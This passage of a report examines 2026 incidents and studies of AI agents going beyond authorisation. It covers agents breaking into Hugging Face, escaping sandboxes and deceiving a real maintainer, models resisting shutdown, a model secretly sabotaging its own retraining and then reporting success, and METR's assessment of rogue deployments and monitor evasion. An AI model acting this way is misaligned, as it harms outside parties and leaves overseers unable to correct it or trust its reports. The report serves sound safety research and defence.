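Many headlines called these agents rogue, but nearly every disclosure has drawn the objection that they were only doing what people had told them to do. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

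Higgins objects more strongly, arguing that "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, but that AI can't make independent decisions and nothing suggests OpenAI had forbidden its agents to hack. He thinks the word helps companies avoid blame for software they built and failed to restrict. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, makes a narrower point about the AISI case. After reading the exact instructions, which AISI published, he concludes that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes, like a genie granting a wish too literally.

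The reply is that the actions were unauthorised whatever the motive. Hugging Face had not agreed to an attack, and OpenAI says its models had no authority to access the Australian websites as they did. An agent can break a rule to finish a task, just as an employee can forge a signature to close a sale for their employer.

The objection is strongest for most of Anthropic's runs, in which the models were told to break into something and given false information about where they were. It is fairly strong for AISI's, because the instructions did not rule out real targets, although a person who invented false identities to trick a stranger could hardly claim not to know it was wrong. It is weak for Hugging Face. According to METR, the instructions made clear that agents should use only the flaw specified in the task, and the agents discussed this limit at length. Many took part in the attack even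 though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt, so outsiders can't check the wording as Schneier did with AISI's.

The definition of self-proliferation requires only that a model acts without human permission, whatever its motive. An agent that copied itself onto other machines to help it finish a spreadsheet would meet the definition as fully as one that did so to survive, and would be just as hard to shut down. Motive does matter for prevention. If agents attack outside systems because training rewarded cheating and the task had no honest solution, developers can change the training and the tasks. A model with a hidden aim would be harder to fix.

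Higgins's concern about blame is reasonable, but it doesn't require denying that the agents exceeded their permission. A company can be responsible for what its agents do without having authorised it. The Australian review takes roughly this position. It expects AI systems to keep behaving in ways that are hard to predict, and says harmful conduct should have meaningful consequences for the companies that develop them.

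## Whether models would try, and METR's assessment of four companies

The agents in the July incidents were trying to finish their tasks, and nobody was threatening to shut them down, so the incidents show little about what models would do if they had a reason to escape. Researchers study this in controlled experiments, where they invent a scenario that gives a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, run it many times, and count how often the model misbehaves.

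The recent experiments mostly test related behaviour, such as ignoring an order to stop or sabotaging a project. None of those described below gave a model the chance to copy its own weights. The closest evidence on copying still comes from the Fudan team's test, in which a model copied itself after researchers asked it to keep a system running, and from Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of agents that had permission to add copies.

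### Ignoring an order to stop

Palisade ran the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. Models worked through maths problems and were warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and resistance reached 97% despite explicit instructions not to interfere. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) adds that resistance fell when Palisade made it clearer that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Most models still resisted sometimes, and Grok 4 did so about 90% of the time.

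It is unclear how much of this reflects anything like a drive to survive. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, point out that a carefully built scenario might push a model into almost any behaviour, in which case resistance to shutdown would be nothing special. A low rate of resistance is also ambiguous, because a model that leaves the script alone may only have learned not to interfere with procedures people have set up, and might still resist a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown.

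*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of agents doing ordinary work rather than a specially built scenario. The researchers cut a recording off at some point, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done through typed commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). They used six versions of the request and ten insertion points, for a total of 63,000 tests. Before deciding whether to stop, the model could ask for a check that the request carried a trusted operator's digital signature.

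Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third set, they hid a fake request in a file the agent was reading, and the right response was to carry on. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
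|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 looks like one of the more defiant models when it can't verify who is asking, but it complied once it could. It also ignored nearly all the fake requests, as its operator would want. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who asked. A shutdown test that gives the model no way to verify the request therefore partly measures how suspicious the model is.

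Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures to comply. On SWE-chat, 61% of them came after the model had asked for the check and received confirmation. Those cases made up a little under 1% of all the tests on those sessions. The models' stated reasons were mostly mundane. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model put the task first. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. None of the named categories is a wish to keep running, although 17% of the failures were classed as "other".

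These rates are much lower than Palisade's, but the two tests measured different behavior, so the gap isn't evidence that models have become more compliant. Palisade counted interference with the shutdown mechanism, while in ShutdownMod the model only had to decide whether to stop working. In real use, an operator who can end the program doesn't need the model's agreement.

### What makes misbehaviour more likely

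A single rate gives little idea of why a model misbehaved, so Järviniemi and Makins of UK AISI measured how the rate changes when one feature of the scenario changes. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. In one, the model was a security analyst and could fail to report a self-exfiltration incident. They varied 12 features independently, tested 23 models, and collected 628,653 samples.

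Six of the twelve features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent that pursues a goal and weighs consequences. These included whether the agent's goals conflict with people's, whether it faces replacement, and whether misbehaving would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid misbehaving or to act independently.

The researchers reported effects as changes in odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rise from 33% to 50% doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 1% to 2%. The statistical model has the form

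log(odds of misbehaving) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where b depends on the model and the scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature.

Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what the statistical model could explain. The share was between 30% and 70% for most AI models and showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Of these features, giving the AI model a goal and putting its goals in conflict with people's had the most consistent effects. Where either had a large effect, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. The threat of replacement had less consistent effects. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't choosing actions for their consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the models may have missed this feature, because the scenarios often signalled it more subtly than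 threats or conflicts.

More capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's. The effect was largest for the Claude 4.5 models, partly because of a scenario in which the user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase and the model doesn't send it. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first. That counts as misbehaviour under the study's rules, but a careful assistant might do the same.

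The study doesn't estimate how often models misbehave in normal use, and the newest models it tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current. Its most useful finding may be that the team typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of the scenarios and had to revise them until some appeared.

### Contrived scenarios and suspicious models

Revising a scenario until a model misbehaves is a reasonable way to find out whether it can happen, but it distorts any rate measured afterwards. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time whatever the scenario, and researchers try 50 versions with 20 runs each. There is a 55% chance that the model will misbehave in four or more of the 20 runs of at least one version. If the researchers pick that version, remove the threat of shutdown and run it another 20 times, they should expect about one case. It would look as though the threat had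 caused the other cases. *Propensity Inference* calls this circular analysis. The paper reduces the problem by testing each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, but acknowledges that scenarios built to produce misbehaviour may not resemble ordinary use.

The same problem affects a study with much more dramatic results. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI company that was about to train away part of a model's ability to report on itself. The model under test had objected, and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it secretly made the training ineffective, reported success, and admitted this only under direct questioning. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once. The other ten models never did in their combined 200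 runs, though each interfered openly in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

Eleven cases in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The researchers also advise against ranking models by these results, because they had refined the scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that did well might have done worse on a different version of the scenario.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion made little visible difference. But a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

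A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make it behave better or worse. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in a simulated company, where some resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test. But a model might behave worse if it believes that no real people can be hurt. UK AISI had to consider this possibility after its July incident, because Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

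Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the moment just before the attack, this time in an actual simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the software maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would cause harm. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

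Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model finds bad arguments for the conclusion that lets it continue. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. At the least, what a model says it should do when asked is a poor guide to what it will do halfway through a hard task.

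The newest models are even harder to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limit of its own assessment, which is that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes.

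More realistic tests help somewhat. Outside judges found the ShutdownMod tests built from real developers' conversations much harder to recognise as tests than those built from benchmarks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests that four models from 2025 could barely distinguish from real use. It also notes that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught. A realistic test can't rule that out if the model still thinks someone could be watching.

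Training can also make test results harder to interpret. Anthropic has reported substantial progress against blackmail in its original scenarios. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why* as one of several problems that surfaced in the company's Claude 4 models. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

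### The Frontier Risk Report

METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or synthetic demonstrations when it assessed four companies in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examines whether AI agents working inside those companies could have started a rogue deployment, and how hard it would have been to stop. The report grew out of METR's plan to assess the whole industry regularly, which it set out in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

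Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what non-public information it could disclose, and wrote the public report. METR assessed companies rather than individual models so that the assessment could cover systems in internal use and didn't depend on a public release.

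METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity.

The evidence on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information about how the companies used agents. METR found that agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or searching for security flaws. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth, and anticipating what an opponent would do. Starting unauthorised agents is mostly engineering work, but keeping them running when the company wants to remove them depends on the skills they are weaker at.

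To assess motive, METR collected incidents from companies' public documents, the companies' private reports, and its own tests, where agents had sometimes cheated. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it tried to hide this. METR found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" overreached or deceived, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to finish it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

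This is probably the least direct part of the argument. Cheating on a task is very different from setting up agents that run without permission, and METR's evidence doesn't include an agent that set up others in this way. METR claims only that a motive was plausible. An agent could have a motive without any ambition beyond its task, if extra agents or computing power would help complete it.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor that read the reasoning had a good chance of seeing a plan. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could make it readable but misleading. Their monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its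 monitoring, and METR concluded that getting past it would be possible but very hard for the models of the time.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale if the company was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected that agents could plausibly make rogue deployments substantially more robust within months, as models improved.

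The attack on Hugging Face came about two months after publication and is a partial check on these conclusions. The agents' unauthorised joint project supports METR's view that agents could start something of this kind, and their aim of fooling a scorer fits METR's account of motive. The attack is much weaker evidence about robustness, because the agents went unnoticed while nobody was looking for them, whereas METR's limit applied to a company that was actively investigating. The assessment was also four months old by then, and METR had warned that it would quickly become outdated.

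### What a voluntary assessment can leave out

METR writes that it did not design the exercise to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company began the process and withdrew. A company with embarrassing results would have had more reason to leave, so the four that stayed could make the industry look safer than it was.

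The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

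METR also depends on good relations with the companies it assesses. It admits that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell which of the four was most at risk. METR still stands by its conclusions. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies do supply access and free use of their models. METR needs that access to do this work, and a company loses little by refusing it.

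METR tentatively planned a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026 (*Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*), but no repeat covering all four companies seems to have appeared by early December. METR's more recent reviews of Anthropic alone show how much the terms of a review can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

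Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much more access for this study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The new terms allowed METR to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR had also told readers of the Frontier Risk Report that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In both cases, readers have to rely on METR's account of what the redacted evidence showed.

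Government bodies don't necessarily have more power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal right to test a company's models. Nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to provide a model before release.

Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks verification is the wrong aim for now, because most of companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators. The Anthropic study shows how hard it will be to publish such evidence. Anthropic said it made redactions to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. If the information could do that, publishing evidence about the risk could also increase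 the risk.

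## How to test for the capability without enabling it

The most informative test of self-proliferation would give a model its own weights, some money and an open internet connection, and see whether it spread. But a model that passed would then be spreading in the real world, which is what the testers want to prevent. A safer test withholds some of these resources, so a model that fails it might still succeed with all of them. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, who says that letting a model loose on the internet "has a blast radius". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests can't perfectly match real conditions and that, given the containment failures of 2026, testers shouldn't try to reproduce them.

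Testers have to decide which real-world conditions to leave out of a test, and a choice that was sensible for one model may be wrong for the next. AISI says that the open internet access and disabled misuse filters in its July test were common practice among evaluators. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

### RepliBench's choice: parts instead of the whole

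UK AISI's RepliBench used separate sandboxed tests for whether a model could take its weights, find money, and set up a copy that lasted. UK AISI kept these tests separate rather than combining them into one task so that no successful run would leave a model with money, weights and a place to run all at once.

In one task, the agent must open an account with Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider. UK AISI simulated the sign-up, including email and text message verification, so no real company receives a false application and nobody rents a real server. The simulation also stays the same from year to year, which makes scores easier to compare, and an agent can fail repeatedly without being blocked. But a real provider might become suspicious a week later and close the account, so passing the simulation is weaker evidence than passing on the real site. The simulation can also underestimate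 a model's capability, since the models that noticed it and refused to continue might have scored higher with a more convincing imitation.

The task on obtaining weights involves a similar compromise. The agent has to move a set of model weights past defences the testers set up, so no developer has to expose a commercial model's weights. The score's usefulness depends on how closely those defences resemble a real company's, which outsiders mostly can't check.

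The biggest drawback of testing the parts separately is the loss of evidence about how they work together. UK AISI named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work, and said that the complexity of real systems makes them hard to build. As a step in that direction, its ControlArena project imitates the inside of an AI laboratory with realistic security measures. The copying experiments by Palisade and others joined several steps, but under easier conditions. Public tests so far have covered either the separate parts in some detail or a simplified version of the whole.

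### Containing the agent during a test

Isolated machines limit the damage if an agent does something unexpected. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes a benchmark of 18 scenarios in which an agent tries to get out of a container, a common and fairly light form of sandbox. The container runs inside a hardened virtual machine (a simulated computer with stronger isolation), so an agent that escapes the container is still confined. The test still provides nearly as much evidence about the container's security, since the agent can attack it freely. The extra layer was also necessary, because one model found a way out that the designers hadn't intended.

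The result is less informative about other kinds of barriers. Every successful breakout in AISI's benchmark used an already public weakness, and no model solved the hardest scenarios. But OpenAI's agents escaped in July through previously unknown flaws. A model's score against known weaknesses can therefore make a sandbox look safer than it is.

Testers can also require a person to approve each risky action before the agent takes it. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues had someone watch each of their 48 runs, which was a manageable number. But if an agent took 500 actions per run and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing one run would take more than four hours, and reviewing 122 runs, the number in AISI's July test, would take about 500 hours. Reviewers will let risky actions through when they are tired, and if they are strict, they may lower the score by blocking steps that a real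 escape would include. AI companies now leave most of this work to automated monitors.

Before the run begins, testers also set limits on how long it may last, how much computing it may use, and which systems the agent may touch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state the boundaries in every prompt, as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the sandbox fails. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompts had instead made a claim like the second one, and it was false. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to question whether the systems they saw were real.

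Written boundaries also have drawbacks. An obedient model may avoid a route that a criminal would have told it to take, and a list of permitted targets lets the model confirm that it is being tested. Written boundaries are also weak protection on their own. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to give agents credentials that expire quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

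A stopping rule ends a run when a specified event occurs. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The testers learn that the model tried, but not whether it would have succeeded, and a false alarm can cut short a run that was going well. If a model succeeds in 30 runs out of 100 and the monitor stops another 20, its success rate without the monitor could be from 30% to 50%. Counting the stopped runs as failures would give the lowest figure, 30%.

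A slower rule for pausing an agent preserves more evidence but allows more harm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full time, an agent can act for an hour before it is paused. In one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, 15 outside systems ran a model's malicious software within about an hour of the software's publication, so a rule like this can't replace isolation.

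### What testers leave out of print

A detailed account of a successful test could help someone with bad intentions repeat it. AISI released its container benchmark with scenarios based only on known kinds of weakness, and kept a private set for its own use. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for auditors, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. Outsiders can then check part of the work but can't rerun all of it.

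Withholding material also protects the test. According to OpenAI, its agents could easily produce the answers to ExploitGym's tasks without solving them because the code behind it was public. Such a score measures an agent's ability to find the answers. The same could happen with any published test of self-proliferation if an agent looks it up or a later model is trained on its text.

### Why a low score may mislead

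The simplest reason a test can miss a capability is that it includes too few attempts. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Even much lower rates matter when many agents are running. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test.

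Short attempts can also understate what a model can do. In AISI's container benchmark, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, but a criminal, or a company running a long job, might allow far more. AISI therefore plotted success against budget rather than giving a single figure, so that readers can see whether the curve is still rising. OpenAI reports that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove the Hugging Face attack. A test of the same model with a small computing budget might have missed the behaviour.

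Weak tools can also lower a model's test results. CSIS notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolding, time and the user's expertise. To account for this, evaluators try several set-ups and report the best result, or train the model further on similar tasks, but both take time and access that outsiders may not have. Canal told Axios that independent evaluators previously had about five weeks with a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes short testing windows and dependence on companies' goodwill as continuing problems.

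A model might also fail on purpose. Testers can read its reasoning, check what it did instead of relying on its report, and compare its results with those on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If a model can install complicated software on a new server but fails when the software is a copy of itself, it probably has the skill and may be refusing or deliberately underperforming. In either case, the score is a poor measure of what the model can do.

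Keeping a model from realising that it is being tested is harder, because a sandbox contains clues. AISI reported in April 2026 that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. An agent that knows it is inside a government testing laboratory has good reason to think that any bank or cloud provider it encounters there is fake, and it may refuse the task or stop trying. Evaluators can at least report separately on the runs in which a model mentions a test.

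Most ways of correcting a misleadingly low score make the test more dangerous. Testers give the model more attempts, larger budgets, better tools, fewer filters and more convincing surroundings. Anthropic makes a related point about hacking tests, which reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles and which evaluators run many thousands of times. An evaluator who wants to be confident that a failure shows a real lack of ability therefore needs stronger containment than one who accepts the first result.

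### What evaluators changed after July 2026

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all paused some of their work after the July incidents and announced similar changes.

| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Testers must justify it each time | Off by default in hacking tests, with extra checks where a test needs it | More controls between high-risk work and the internet, so that one break-in isn't enough to reach it |
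| Live monitoring | Can flag or block actions outside the task | Blocks escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person | Required in all tests with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above |
| Task design | Checks that the intended solution works | Solvable tasks, with the boundaries in every prompt | Training that rewards a model for stopping safely when a task is broken |
| Return to testing | Most testing by 1 October | Internal and outside hacking tests by 31 August | Some research work by late August, under the new controls |

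AISI drew three lessons: internet access must be justified, tests need monitoring while they run, and designs should assume that a capable agent may go beyond what it is authorised to do. The third changes AISI's approach the most. AISI had relied on safety training to keep agents away from real people, and now writes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Live monitoring is meant to speed up detection. The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes by October, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and describes them as the first phase of the work.

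Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For most high-risk tests, it had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. When it searched its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach outside resources. It found that models had used various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

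Anthropic also asks outside testers to check their sandbox before the real test by having the model try to escape from it. This trial takes place without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model must stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic advises testers to run the trial at length, because a short one can miss rare escapes. If a model finds a way out once in 1,000 runs, a trial of 100 runs would miss the weakness 90% of the time, but the model would almost certainly find it during a real test of 5,000 runs.

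At OpenAI, the agents escaped the sandbox through its one permitted connection, to an internal service that supplied software packages. The company had tested and validated that sandbox beforehand. It has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and it continuously uses its own models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, that would mean about 17% fewer test runs.

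OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made after it had studied the incident and used what it learned to improve its monitors, so it may be too optimistic about a new kind of attack. The estimate is still a strong argument for monitoring tests as they run, because no such monitor was running on the tests at the time.

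Checking that tasks have a solution makes testing safer and improves the evidence it produces, which is unusual among these reforms. A broken task lowers a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, and it pushes the agent to look for answers where it shouldn't. Fixing the task doesn't require making the test less realistic.

These changes bind only the organisations that adopted them and the testers who need those organisations' models. AISI is now working with developers on shared practice, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it isn't trying to impose requirements. Cotra doubts that better sandboxes can be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". The July escape supports her view, since the models found flaws that OpenAI's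 own testing had missed. This is a reason to also change how companies train their models, but containment is still useful because even a barrier that eventually fails gives a monitor more time.

### The argument over disconnected networks

Some security experts want to put the most capable models on an air-gapped network, which has no physical connection to the internet or other systems. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture, who thinks an air gap is now necessary because agents will look for weaknesses in any weaker isolation. Stella Biderman, head of the research group EleutherAI, also calls for air-gapped networks in TechCrunch's *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk*. An air gap would have prevented the incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI, although one began with a configuration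 mistake and the other with a real escape.

Critics object that disconnected tests measure less. *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet ?*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, cites researchers who say that a strict air gap reduces realism. In TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argues that a test must resemble the real threat as closely as possible. Some specialists are considering giving sandboxes controlled internet access, which would reverse a generation of practice. TNW points out that Irregular has an interest here, because its own configuration mistakes let models reach the internet. Some support for stricter isolation is also commercial, since one of the companies Alspach quotes offers customers a secure place to test AI models.

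Outside testers have difficulty fully disconnecting the test environment because they usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, which requires at least one connection. Anthropic's rules allow that connection and forbid all others by default. To remove it, the tester would have to work in the developer's building or receive a copy of the weights, which would create another copy that could be stolen. Full disconnection is easier for developers testing their own models and for anyone testing an open-weight model.

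An air gap reduces realism more for some abilities than for others. Tests of copying lose fairly little, because testers can fill a closed network with real machines and real software, as Guan and colleagues did with their 33. Earning money and staying hidden depend much more on how customers, banks, fraud investigators and system owners react, which is hard to simulate. Agents on the open internet would meet real ones, but those people have not agreed to take part, just as the software maintainer whom an agent in AISI's test tried to deceive had not.

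## Gaps in monitoring and the fixes reported

Models are tested for a limited period, but may then be used for months in thousands of organisations. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The 2026 incidents exposed weaknesses in monitoring and investigation. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the "monitorability" of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many of the techniques are new, and AISI says researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

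### Who can see what a model does

No single organisation sees everything that a deployed model does.

| Who is watching | What they can usually see | Where their view ends |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Requests to its own servers, and the model's answers and written reasoning | At those servers; it can't see a copy running elsewhere |
| A business customer | What its own agents do with the software and accounts it gave them | At its own systems; it often gets only a summary of the model's reasoning |
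| A cloud company | Who rents which machines, how heavily they use them and how much data moves | At the customer's programs, which it doesn't normally inspect |
| A payment firm | Who pays whom, and how much | At the payment; it can't see what a rented machine then does |
| The owner of an affected system | Activity on its own machines | At its own network; it may not know who or what is behind the activity |
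| A government | What companies, victims and its own testers tell it | It usually has no direct view of a model in use |

The attack on Hugging Face shows what can happen when evidence is split between organisations. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was responsible. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were involved. OpenAI was running the agents responsible on its own machines but didn't know about the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the incident had affected its data. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, nine days after the agents first broke in. By then, OpenAI had found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already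 replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them.

Intermediaries can sometimes act against harmful activity by an AI model without knowing whose model it is. When Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software during one of Anthropic's tests, the public registry's security system removed it after about an hour. But an intermediary can host part of an attack even if its own systems are secure. OpenAI's agents worked inside a program belonging to one of Modal's customers, and Modal says nobody compromised its platform.

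Governments mostly depend on what others tell them. The Australian government learned of a June breach in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the European Union's rules may not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a model OpenAI used only internally.

No developer monitors an open-weight model that someone runs privately, so the person running it decides whether to monitor it. A cloud company or a victim might still notice something, but neither can see the model's reasoning. This matters more as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays that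 small, hacking skills that a developer can monitor today will be available within about half a year in models that no developer monitors.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. The people who later led the company's response to security alerts did not know about the board or understand its significance.

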